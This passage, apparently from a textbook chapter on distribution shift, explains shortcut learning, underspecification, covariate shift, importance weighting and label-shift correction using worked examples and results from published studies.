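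Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran a similar experiment with clear photographs. They put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, and trained neural networks to tell the animals apart. The networks reached an AUROC of 0.92 on new images watermarked in the same proportions, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained with equally common watermarks scored 0.89 on both tests. The team also tried five popular methods for drawing heat maps of the pixels that matter to a network. The maps highlighted the watermark whether or not the network had learned to use it, so they were a poor substitute for testing on images where the watermark no longer predicted the animal.

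More photographs of the same kind would not solve this problem, because the best predictor for the training distribution uses the watermark. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure. One of their examples is a network that diagnosed skin cancer partly from the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have relied on information outside the image.

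### Birds on land and water

Shortcuts also cause failures in tasks that do not require them. The standard experiment comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They combined photographs of birds with separate photographs of landscapes to make a dataset called Waterbirds, in which the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. About 95% of the birds in the training set have a matching background:

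| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The bird determines the label regardless of the background, so P(Y|X) would stay the same if waterbirds on land became common. This change would be a covariate shift, and a predictor that used only the bird would be the best one before and after the shift.

Sagawa and colleagues took a network that already recognised everyday objects and trained it further on these images. It classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On new images its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 60.0%. In a similar task, predicting hair colour from photographs of celebrities, the shortcut was gender, and accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group.

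Worst-group accuracy is now the usual measure of reliance on shortcuts, but it varies a good deal with the training settings. Other teams have reported 70% to 74% for standard training on Waterbirds, so comparisons are safest within a single paper. Some of the Waterbirds labels are also wrong, as Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, though they and most other teams use the uncorrected version.

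### Many predictors with the same score

A network that uses the bird and a network that uses both bird and background can score almost equally well on a random held-out set. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do equally well on the training distribution. Details such as the random starting values of the weights can then determine which one it returns.

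Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this difference, but not β or D separately. Both β = 0.4 with D = 5 and β = 0.25 with D = 20 give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But in the standard epidemic model, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 48% in the second.

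D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in neural networks by training the same model several times, each time with a different random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. They compared the trained models on an ordinary held-out test and on stress tests, each of which checks a specific kind of behaviour.

- **Photographs.** They trained 50 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy on the ordinary test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the test images it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's ordinary score was of little use for predicting its score on the altered images.
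- **Sentences.** They trained the language model BERT from scratch five times, then adapted each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The correlation with human judgements was between 0.87 and 0.90 for all 100 predictors. The stress test compared sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with the same sentence about a man or a woman. The correlation between a predictor's gender associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.
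- **Kidney injury.** They trained 15 models on hospital records to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. On a standard measure for rare events, the models scored between 34.6 and 36.6. The team then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that are not needed for the diagnosis. Scores fell and spread out. Two models that differed only in their seed changed their decisions mostly for different patients.

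In the kidney study, a model trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test as one trained with it. The size of the effect varied between stress tests. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual settings, the standard deviation among the 50 image networks was only 0.2 points. D'Amour and colleagues argue that their method understates the problem, since developers also make arbitrary choices about network design, learning rate and much else.

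Underspecification explains why identically trained networks differ, but not why, in study after study, standard training on Waterbirds produces networks that use the background. If the choice among equally good predictors were purely random, some of those networks should ignore the background.

### Why a perfect feature can lose

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trace this preference to the loss function. They study a model simple enough for a proof:

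- The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
- The shortcut Z equals Y with probability 0.9 in training and 0.1 in deployment.
- The input has d columns. The first is B·Z, the shortcut multiplied by a constant B. The second is Y itself, a perfect stable feature. The rest are random noise.

A linear model computes a score, f(x) = a·B·Z + s·Y + (weighted noise), and predicts +1 if the score is positive. With a = 0, s = 1 and no weight on the noise, it would never make a mistake. Puli and colleagues trained such a model on 1,000 cases with B = 10 and d = 300. It classified all the training cases correctly, but its accuracy in deployment was below 40%, which is worse than random guessing.

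The usual loss function for classification is cross-entropy, or log loss. For a case with label y it equals log(1 + exp(−m)), where m = y·f(x) is the margin. The margin is positive if the prediction is right, and larger if the score is further from zero. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Training therefore goes on enlarging the margins after every training case is right. Earlier research had proved that, if a linear model can classify all the training cases correctly, the direction of its weights converges to the max-margin solution:

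minimise |w|² such that yᵢ·f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training case i

Here |w|² is the sum of the squared weights. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how this favours the shortcut. Suppose there are 10,000 training cases, 3,000 columns of noise and B = 10, and the shortcut disagrees with the label in only 10 cases, the counterexamples. Using only the stable feature requires s = 1, so |w|² = 1. Using only the shortcut requires a = 0.1, so |w|² = 0.01, but this misclassifies the 10 counterexamples, with margins of −1.

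Small weights on the noise can correct the counterexamples, because each has its own random pattern across the 3,000 columns. Raising their margins from −1 to 1 adds about 4 × 10/3,000 = 0.013 to |w|². These weights also disturb the other margins slightly, but even after compensating for that, the total stays below 0.1. Memorising the ten exceptions therefore takes less than a tenth of the |w|² needed to use the feature that is always right.

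The theorem makes this precise. Let n be the number of training cases and k the number of counterexamples. There are constants C₁ and C₂ such that, if n is large enough and

k < n/10, d ≥ C₁·k·log(3n) and B > C₂·√(d/k),

then with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) the max-margin solution has a·B > s. In words, if counterexamples are rare enough, there is enough noise to memorise them by, and the shortcut is large enough, the model depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature. A new counterexample has the margin s − a·B plus random noise. This is centred below zero, so the model gets at most half of such cases right. The result can hold even when the model has fewer weights than training cases, so an oversized model is not a necessary part of the explanation.

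The theorem's result depends heavily on the constant B, which Puli and colleagues chose to reproduce the common observation that networks learn shortcuts first. The theorem therefore shows that a model can rely on a shortcut even when a stable feature predicts the label perfectly, but not that this will happen with every real shortcut.

They propose making the margins equal. A shortcut raises the margins of most cases and lowers those of the counterexamples, so using it makes the margins unequal. They prove that, in the same model, if there are fewer columns than training cases, a classifier with exactly the same positive margin on every training case must put no weight on the shortcut or the noise. In practice, they use loss functions that fall until the margin reaches a threshold and then rise. One is the log loss plus a penalty proportional to f(x)².

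They tested four such losses on Waterbirds, the hair-colour task (CelebA) and the detection of toxic online comments (CivilComments), where mentions of demographic groups are the shortcut. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over two runs. "Groups known" means the team chose the training settings using validation examples with known groups.

| | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
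| Standard loss, groups known | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Margin-control losses, groups known | 79.4–82.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 67.8–69.9% |
| Standard loss, groups unknown | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Margin-control losses, groups unknown | 70.3–76.7% | 74.5–78.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

All four losses beat standard training on every dataset, which supports the argument, though two runs is a small sample. They still misclassify between 19.5% and 25.5% of the worst Waterbirds group, so large margins are probably not the only cause.

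Later work limits how far the theorem applies to real networks. Hill and colleagues retrained the final layer of several networks and found that it approached the max-margin solution extremely slowly, and had not reached it after ten times the usual number of training steps. The smallest margin in a group was also only weakly correlated with accuracy in that group (0.27 to 0.29 on Waterbirds). The max-margin solution may therefore be a poor description of networks trained for an ordinary length of time. Controlling margins can still help these networks, because margins become unequal long before training reaches that solution.

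### Simple features come first

A popular rival explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple features and neglect complicated ones. Puli and colleagues object that this describes early training but does not explain why a network fails to learn the better feature later. They add that the two features in their example are equally simple, since each is a single column. That depends on what counts as simple, because the values in the shortcut's column are ten times as large, which makes it faster to learn.

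*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) connects the two explanations. In its setup, each input is a string of d entries, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so a network has to combine them. The third entry is a shortcut that matches the label except in a small share λ of cases.

A small neural network provably learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. The shortcut comes first because it is simpler than the true rule. The log loss then slows down the learning of everything else. A training case with margin m affects the weights in proportion to 1/(1 + exp(m)), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 but less than 0.01 at a margin of 5. Once the shortcut has given most cases a large margin, those cases contribute little to learning the true rule.

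If λ shrinks fast enough as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on cases that fit the shortcut and 0% on counterexamples. This happens even when the data would be enough to learn the true rule if there were no shortcut. In simulations with more counterexamples, some neurons eventually learned the true rule while others kept the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar have proved this only for an idealised version with one neuron. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also proves that a different simplified network learns shortcuts first in early training.

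### Rare counterexamples and unused features

The share of counterexamples matters in photographs too. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) made versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. They tested the trained networks on ordinary images and on images of birds against a plain grey background.

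| Training images with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The networks made errors because they gave the background too much weight. The last column shows that they could recognise the birds almost equally well however many counterexamples the training data contained, although the middle column suggests that there were too few.

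Fitting the counterexamples in training is not enough for a network to generalise well. Sagawa and colleagues' network classified all 56 training images of waterbirds on land correctly, but its worst-group accuracy on new images was only 60.0%. When they minimised the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, with ordinary settings, that accuracy rose to 76.9%. It reached 86.0% when they also stopped training early, which makes memorising harder. Standard training with early stopping scored only 6.7%. A network that cannot memorise the exceptions has to get some training images wrong, and misclassifying a group of 56 adds little to the average loss.

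Kirichenko and colleagues proposed a repair that requires less computation. They kept a network's earlier layers and retrained only the last one, which combines the features those layers compute into a prediction. For the retraining, they used a small dataset in which all four groups were equally common. This matched or beat the best methods of the time.

Their Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so the useful features may have come from there. The team therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with a simple shortcut in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. When the shortcut matched the label in 95% or 99% of cases, retraining the last layer could recover the harder feature almost perfectly. When the shortcut always matched the label, this still worked for handwritten digits and clothing, but not reliably for cars and trucks.

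Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, found that the last layer causes much, but not all, of the extra error that comes from learning a shortcut. They trained some parts of a network on images with a shortcut and other parts on the same images without it. Across three datasets and four network designs, when the shortcut was very common, training the last layer without it and the earlier layers with it removed 67% to 88% of the extra errors. The earlier layers caused the remaining errors because they had partly lost the features needed to recognise the object. The word "sufficient" in the title of Kirichenko and colleagues' paper is therefore too strong.

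In controlled comparisons, Hill and colleagues also found that retraining helped when the groups in the new data were better balanced and hurt when they were worse balanced. It did not help when the new examples contained as few counterexamples as the original training set, although some earlier results had suggested that it would. Retraining is therefore mainly an efficient way to use additional counterexamples. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) still describes it as the state of the art for this kind of problem.

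Balancing the groups protects against a change in their sizes, but the contents of a group can also change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested this by changing which species made up the smallest group in Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy fell notably for most of the existing methods, including some that had done well on the original images.

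## How much harm is done when only the inputs change?

Waterbirds showed that a covariate shift can do harm even though the correct label for each picture stays the same. A fixed predictor is right as often as before on any particular input, but its average accuracy falls if the inputs it handles badly become more common.

### Three ways to do badly on the new inputs

Suppose a blood marker indicates a disease when it is above 50 in young people and above 70 in older people. The marker is between 50 and 70 in 10% of young people and 30% of older people. The training data contain 9,900 young people and 100 older people, but the two groups are equally common in deployment.

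The first possible problem is limited model capacity. If the model has to use one cut-off for everyone, these are its error rates:

| Cut-off | Young | Old | Training distribution | Deployment distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 30% | 0.3% | 15% |
| 70 | 10% | 0% | 9.9% | 5% |

Standard training chooses 50, which leads to three times as many errors in deployment as 70 would.

A model with a separate cut-off for each age group could be right every time, but it would have to learn the cut-off for the old from only 100 people. Small groups give imprecise estimates. For example, if 20% of each group had the disease, the standard deviation of the estimated rate would be 0.4 percentage points for the young and 4 points for the old.

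Finally, the training data might contain no old people. Any cut-off for them would then fit the data equally well, so which one the model learned would depend on its design or on chance.

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting could not correct for the miscalibrated blood-pressure monitors, but it can help when a model's capacity is limited. The method goes back to work by Shimodaira in 2000. It follows from the definition of the expected loss in deployment, summed over all inputs x and outcomes y:

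deployment risk = Σ P_dep(x) · P(y|x) · loss(f(x), y)

Multiplying and dividing by P_train(x) gives

deployment risk = Σ P_train(x) · P(y|x) · w(x) · loss(f(x), y), where w(x) = P_dep(x) / P_train(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution, so training cases can estimate it:

minimise over f: (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The derivation assumes covariate shift, meaning that P(y|x) is the same in both distributions, so the weights depend only on the inputs. Developers can therefore estimate the weights from unlabelled deployment data, as *Semi-Generative Modelling* (von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog, 2019) points out.

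In the blood-marker example, each young person gets a weight of 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505, and each old person gets 0.5/0.01 = 50. The weighted training error is 15% for a cut-off of 50 and 5% for a cut-off of 70, so training produces the cut-off of 70.

The price is a less precise estimate. A common measure of this is the effective sample size:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 10,000² / 252,525 ≈ 396

If losses vary equally in both groups, the weighted average of 10,000 cases is only as precise as a plain average of 396 cases from the deployment distribution. The 100 old people receive half the total weight. Adding any number of young people would not raise the effective sample size above 400, but adding another 100 old people would raise it to about 784.

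Weighting is impossible if some deployment inputs have no chance of appearing in the training data, because computing w(x) would mean dividing by zero. Statisticians call this a lack of overlap. If the training data include no old people, there is nobody to give the extra weight to. The developer then has to collect new data or make an assumption about how the relation extends to old people, for example that the cut-off is the same at every age.

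Weighting can also be unnecessary. A model is well specified if some setting of its parameters gives the true P(Y|X). Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove that for a broad class of such models, no method can improve on ordinary maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor in the worst case. (Maximum likelihood is standard training with the log loss.) Up to constant and logarithmic factors, its excess loss in deployment is at most

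trace(I_dep · I_train⁻¹) / n

Here I_train and I_dep are Fisher information matrices, which measure how precisely data from each distribution would determine the parameters. For a straight line through the origin, the trace is the average of x² in deployment divided by its average in training. If deployment inputs are twice as large, the model needs about four times as many training cases for the same precision. Weighting would reduce that number by at most a constant factor.

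Ge and colleagues also prove that weighting can be the best method when the model is misspecified, as the single cut-off was, if the weights are bounded. They argue that large modern models are approximately well specified because they can represent almost any relation. But their theorem for well-specified models assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, which is generally false of neural networks. They also cite a proof that unweighted training is not optimal under covariate shift for some very flexible models. In Waterbirds, the network could have represented the correct rule, but standard training led it to a different one.

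### Why weighting does little in large networks

Importance weighting often has little lasting effect on neural networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks with weight ratios from 1:256 to 256:1. The weights made a clear difference early in training, but for most ratios the results eventually became indistinguishable from those of unweighted training. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication with label shift and unequal class sizes, reached a similar conclusion.

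Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, offer a theoretical account based on margins. The basic reason is visible in the log loss. For a case with a large margin m, the loss is close to exp(−m), and multiplying it by a weight w gives

w · exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log w))

An old person in the example counts 99 times as much as a young one. Since log 99 is about 4.6, the weight has the same effect as requiring a margin 4.6 larger. This matters while margins are small, but matters less as training enlarges them. The max-margin solution of a linear model does not depend on the weights.

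Stopping training early preserves some of the effect of importance weighting, as does L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network weights. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) also lists batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. Byrd and Lipton see a drawback in L2 regularisation, because how much the importance weights matter then depends on the strength of the penalty, an unrelated setting that somebody has to choose.

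### A second ImageNet test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set to see how much a small change in the inputs can matter. They took 10,000 photographs from the original source, Flickr, and from a similar period. As in the original project, crowdworkers selected the pictures that showed a given object, such as a throne. The team then removed incorrect labels by hand.

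Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, which the team equated with about five years of progress. With 10,000 pictures, chance could not explain so large a drop. Nor did the models seem to have become too closely adapted to the old test set after years of reuse. In that case the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the older ones:

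new accuracy = 1.11 · old accuracy − 20.2%

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were probably a little harder. To check this, they made three test sets from the same pool of photographs, choosing pictures by their selection frequency. A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who had selected it as an example of its class. For the first set, they tried to match the selection frequencies of the original pictures.

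| How the team chose the new pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequency in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The labels were correct in all three sets, yet average accuracy differed by 14 points depending on which correctly labelled pictures the team included.

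The matched set should have been as easy as the original. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why it was harder. Only about ten workers judged each picture, so some pictures got a high selection frequency by luck. This happened more often among the new candidates, which included many unsuitable pictures, than in ImageNet, whose pictures had already passed a selection. When 40 new workers judged each picture, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for the new one. Correcting for this bias accounted for all but 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop.

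So a difference of less than five points in how readily people recognised the pictures seems to have lowered the models' accuracy by about eight points. This helps explain the drop, but users who take slightly harder pictures will still get worse results.

Two models from 2025 narrowed the gap to between 5 and 7 points, from 10.7 for the best model of 2019. The model in *DINOv3* (2025) learned from pictures without labels. With a simple classifier trained on ImageNet on top, it scored 88.4% on the original test set and 81.4% on the new one. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, trained a model on 5.4 billion pictures with accompanying text. It scored 85.4% and 80.2% without any training on ImageNet's labels. Both models still scored lower on the new pictures than the 2019 model had on the original ones.

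Progress has been faster on more unusual pictures. On ObjectNet, which contains photographs of objects in unusual settings, *DINOv3* reports 79.0%, up from 66.4% for the previous version of the model.

### Shifts in practical tasks

The ImageNet team had tried to avoid a shift. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collected ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, in which the domains were, for example, hospitals, cameras, countries or users.

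"WILDS: A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts" points out that the harm is easy to measure incorrectly. Suppose a model learns to find heads of wheat in photographs of European fields and then does worse in North America. If wheat grows more densely there, the task may be harder even for a model trained on North American fields. The usual measure, the gap in accuracy between European and American pictures, mixes this difficulty with the effect of training in the wrong place. The paper instead compares two models on the same test pictures, one trained only on the original domain and the other on data from the new domain as well. This was possible for only some of the datasets.

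| Task | What is new in the test | In-domain score | Out-of-domain score | Same test cases for both scores? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding wheat heads | Location and period | 63.3 | 49.6 | Yes |
| Identifying a genetic treatment from cell images | Experimental batch | 39.8 | 29.9 | Yes |
| Classifying land use from satellite images (worst region) | Later years | 48.6 | 32.3 | Yes |
| Finding tumours in tissue images | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | No |
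| Identifying animals in camera-trap photographs | Camera | 47.0 | 31.0 | No |
| Completing program code | Software project | 75.4 | 67.9 | No |

The scores are accuracies, except for the animals, which are scored by macro F1, a measure that weights rare and common species equally. In the first three rows, training on data from the new domain raised the score by 10 to 16 points, so the test cases were not simply harder for any model. Three training methods designed for distribution shift rarely did better than standard training and often did worse. They clearly helped only with toxic comments.

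These gaps do not show how much harm a typical shift does, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets with large drops. They left out several others where they found no appreciable drop, including recognising objects for self-driving cars in different places and rating restaurant reviews written by different users.

### Better at home, better away

In the ImageNet experiment, a model's accuracy on the old pictures predicted its accuracy on the new ones almost perfectly. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues tested how general this is, using more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted in-domain against out-of-domain accuracy and measured how well a straight line fitted the points (R² = 1 is a perfect fit). R² was 0.996 across 219 models for ImageNet and its new test set, and 0.984 for the satellite images.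 For the animal photographs, it was 0.881 among models first trained on ImageNet, but only 0.536 among models trained from scratch.

Changing a model's size, training time or number of training examples generally moved it along the line rather than off it. Where models follow the line, a developer who has no data from the new domain can choose the model with the highest in-domain accuracy.

Recht and colleagues show how such a line could arise. Suppose each model has a skill s, each picture has a difficulty t, and the model is right with probability Φ(s − t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², then

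accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Applying Φ⁻¹ to the accuracy gives a number that rises linearly with s. This holds for both test sets, so plotting the two transformed accuracies against each other also gives a straight line. Miller and colleagues used this transformation in their plots. On this account, a shift that changes only the difficulty of the pictures would lower every model's score without changing the models' order. Recht and colleagues offer the account as an illustration, not as the true explanation. Its main simplification is to assume that one kind of skill is enough for every picture.

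That simplification fails for the tissue images. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% at the new hospital. The line also often fails for tabular data, such as census records.

### What an average can hide

Even when in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy correlate strongly overall, the correlation may reverse within some groups of examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections to detect whether an X-ray shows any abnormality, then tested them on a fifth collection. Over all 71,433 test images, in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy had a correlation of 0.86. The team then used an optimisation program to search for the subset of test images with the lowest correlation. On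 a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better in-domain tended to do worse on these images.

They found subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower in other datasets too. These subsets made up about 47% of the test set for toxic comments and 41% for tissue images from one hospital, but only 6% for a collection of drawings and photographs.

Any search for unfavourable cases will find some, so the team chose the images using one group of models and calculated the correlation with another. The reversal was weaker but still present when the two groups had different designs. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and was near zero for the images that models most often got wrong. Patients in the X-ray subset also differed from those in the full test set in sex, race and how often they had certain conditions of the lining of the lungs.

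These checks make chance an unlikely explanation, but they do not establish that shortcuts are the cause. If the fifth collection used slightly different criteria for an abnormality, which would be a concept shift, the models that had best learned the old criteria would make more mistakes on the affected images. Salaudeen and colleagues are also more cautious in the conference version, where they write that the linear relation "can be" a result of averaging, instead of "often" as in the preprint.

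A companion paper, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025), derives conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on shortcuts, and shows that the linear relation disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the popular benchmarks it examines still show the relation. The paper therefore argues that a linear relation on such a benchmark is weak evidence that shortcuts are harmless, because the shortcuts may work equally well in the benchmark's test data.

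### Is it only the inputs that change?

The new ImageNet test set is close to a pure covariate shift. Workers labelled the pictures by looking at them, so P(Y|X) stayed the same if the old and new workers judged pictures in the same way. Recht and colleagues copied the original instructions, but they note that many ImageNet classes have no exact definition and that the choice of workers, their pay and the layout of the task could affect the labels.

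The datasets in WILDS are more mixed. In the cell images, the label is the genetic treatment applied before the picture was taken, so the label causes the input. Von Kügelgen and colleagues explain that if both the domain and the label affect the picture, the picture is a collider, and among identical pictures the label will generally depend on the domain. Suppose one treatment makes cells brighter, and one laboratory also uses a brighter lamp. A bright picture from that laboratory is then weaker evidence of the treatment, so P(Y|X) has changed.

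Covariate shift is still possible when some inputs are effects of the outcome. In an example from von Kügelgen and colleagues, a model predicts a disease from risk factors, such as smoking, and from symptoms. If regions differ only in their risk factors, and the data include those factors, P(Y|X) is the same everywhere. If smoking is missing from the data, it becomes a hidden cause, and P(Y|X) can change as it did for lighters and coughs.

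For the tissue images, it may be impossible to tell a covariate shift from a concept shift. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and if the differences are large enough, no image from one hospital could have come from another. There would then be no shared inputs on which to compare P(Y|X).

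## What happens when only the frequency of outcomes changes?

Label shift, in which P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not, can make a model's predictions badly wrong. But the predictions can be corrected exactly, as long as P(X|Y) has stayed the same.

### One test at two prevalences

Suppose a diagnostic test gives a positive result for 90% of people with a disease (its sensitivity) and a negative result for 90% of people without it (its specificity). A specialist clinic tests 1,000 patients, half of whom have the disease. A screening programme uses the same test on 1,000 people, 5% of whom have the disease.

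| | Clinic (prevalence 50%) | Screening (prevalence 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, positive result | 450 | 45 |
| Ill, negative result | 50 | 5 |
| Well, positive result | 50 | 95 |
| Well, negative result | 450 | 855 |
| Positive results that are right | 90% | 32% |
| Negative results that are right | 90% | 99.4% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

In the screening programme, two out of three positive results are false, because there are now 19 well people for every ill one. Accuracy does not reveal the problem, and neither does AUROC, which does not depend on how common the disease is.

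Accuracy stays at 90% here only because sensitivity and specificity are equal. In general, label shift changes the accuracy of a fixed classifier by

(sensitivity − specificity) × change in prevalence

With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 75%, the same fall in prevalence would lower accuracy from 85% to 76%.

### Correcting the odds

Writing Bayes' rule for "ill" and for "well" and dividing one by the other gives the odds of disease for a person with input x:

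P(ill|x) / P(well|x) = [P(x|ill) / P(x|well)] × [P(ill) / P(well)]

The last factor is the prior odds, meaning the odds before anyone looks at x. Label shift changes the prior odds but not the factor before them, so

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

At the clinic, the odds after a positive result are 9 to 1 and the prior odds are 1 to 1. In the screening programme, the prior odds are 1 to 19. The corrected odds are 9 × 1/19 = 9/19, which is a probability of 9/28, or 32%, as in the table. With more than two possible outcomes, the correction multiplies each outcome's predicted probability by its new frequency divided by its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

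The correction needs no retraining. For a model that outputs probabilities, it is equivalent to moving the cut-off. If a clinic treated anyone with a predicted probability above 50%, the equivalent rule in the screening programme is to treat anyone with an uncorrected prediction above 95%. The right cut-off also depends on how bad each kind of error is. With 45 true and 95 false positives, following up every positive result is still worthwhile if missing a case is more than 2.1 times as bad as a false alarm.

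### Estimating the new frequency without new labels

Often nobody knows the new prevalence. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, show how to estimate it from unlabelled cases. If q is the unknown prevalence, the expected share of positive results is

0.9 × q + 0.1 × (1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8 × q

The screening programme gets 140 positive results from 1,000 people, or 14%. Solving for the prevalence, q, gives (0.14 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.05, or 5%. Using the 14% positive rate as the prevalence would overstate it almost threefold.

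With more classes, the error rates form a confusion matrix, which records how often the model predicts each class for cases of each true class. Developers can measure this matrix on held-out training data. Each predicted class then gives one equation, and solving the equations together gives the new class frequencies. Epidemiologists published a forerunner of this estimator in 1966.

The method assumes that P(X|Y) is fixed, that every outcome that occurs in deployment also occurs in the training data, and that the confusion matrix is invertible. For a test with two results, the last condition means only that ill people test positive at a different rate from well people. The closer the two rates are, the less precise the estimate. With 1,000 people and known error rates, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 1.4 percentage points for the test above. If sensitivity and specificity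 were both 60%, it would be about 7.8 points, which is too imprecise to estimate a prevalence of 5%. If only 8% of results from the original test were positive, the estimate would be −2.5%. Lipton and colleagues replace negative estimates with zero.

They then retrain the model, weighting each training case by the new frequency of its label divided by the old one. Byrd and Lipton's experiments showed that such weights often have little lasting effect on large networks, which is a reason to correct the odds instead.

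Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker had proposed another way to estimate the frequency in 2002. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, describe it as a loop:

1. Start with the prevalence in the training data.
2. Use the current estimate to correct the predicted probability of every new case.
3. Average the corrected probabilities. This average is the new estimate.
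4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

In the screening example, the model gives 140 people a probability of 90% and 860 people a probability of 10%. These probabilities average 21.2%, which is the first estimate of the prevalence. Correcting the probabilities for this prevalence and averaging again gives 12.4%, and further rounds give 9.2%, 7.6% and 6.7%. The estimates settle at 5%, the prevalence that makes the new inputs most probable. Alexandari and colleagues prove that the likelihood of these inputs has no lower peak at which the loop could get stuck.

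### Why calibration matters

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, among people to whom it gives a 90% probability of being ill, 90% are ill. The likelihood method depends on calibration because it uses the model's outputs in place of the true probabilities, as *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) explains.

Suppose the test's software is overconfident and reports 99% and 1% instead of 90% and 10%. The same people test positive, but the likelihood method now gives a prevalence of 13.3% instead of 5%. The confusion-matrix method still gives 5%, because it uses measured error rates, not the reported probabilities. But knowing the prevalence does not correct the individual predictions. Multiplying the reported odds of 99 by 1/19 gives a probability of 84% after a positive result, when the true figure is 32%.

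Neural networks are often overconfident. A popular remedy, temperature scaling, divides all of a network's raw scores by one constant. Alexandari and colleagues found that this can leave the average prediction for a class too high or too low, and that adding a separate constant for each class mostly fixes it. With this calibration, the likelihood method did better than the confusion-matrix methods on handwritten digits, small photographs and images of eyes damaged by diabetes. Alexandari and colleagues also recommend starting the loop from the model's average prediction on held-out training data instead of from the share of positive labels. If the two differ, starting from the share of positive labels can make prevalence appear to change when it hasn't.

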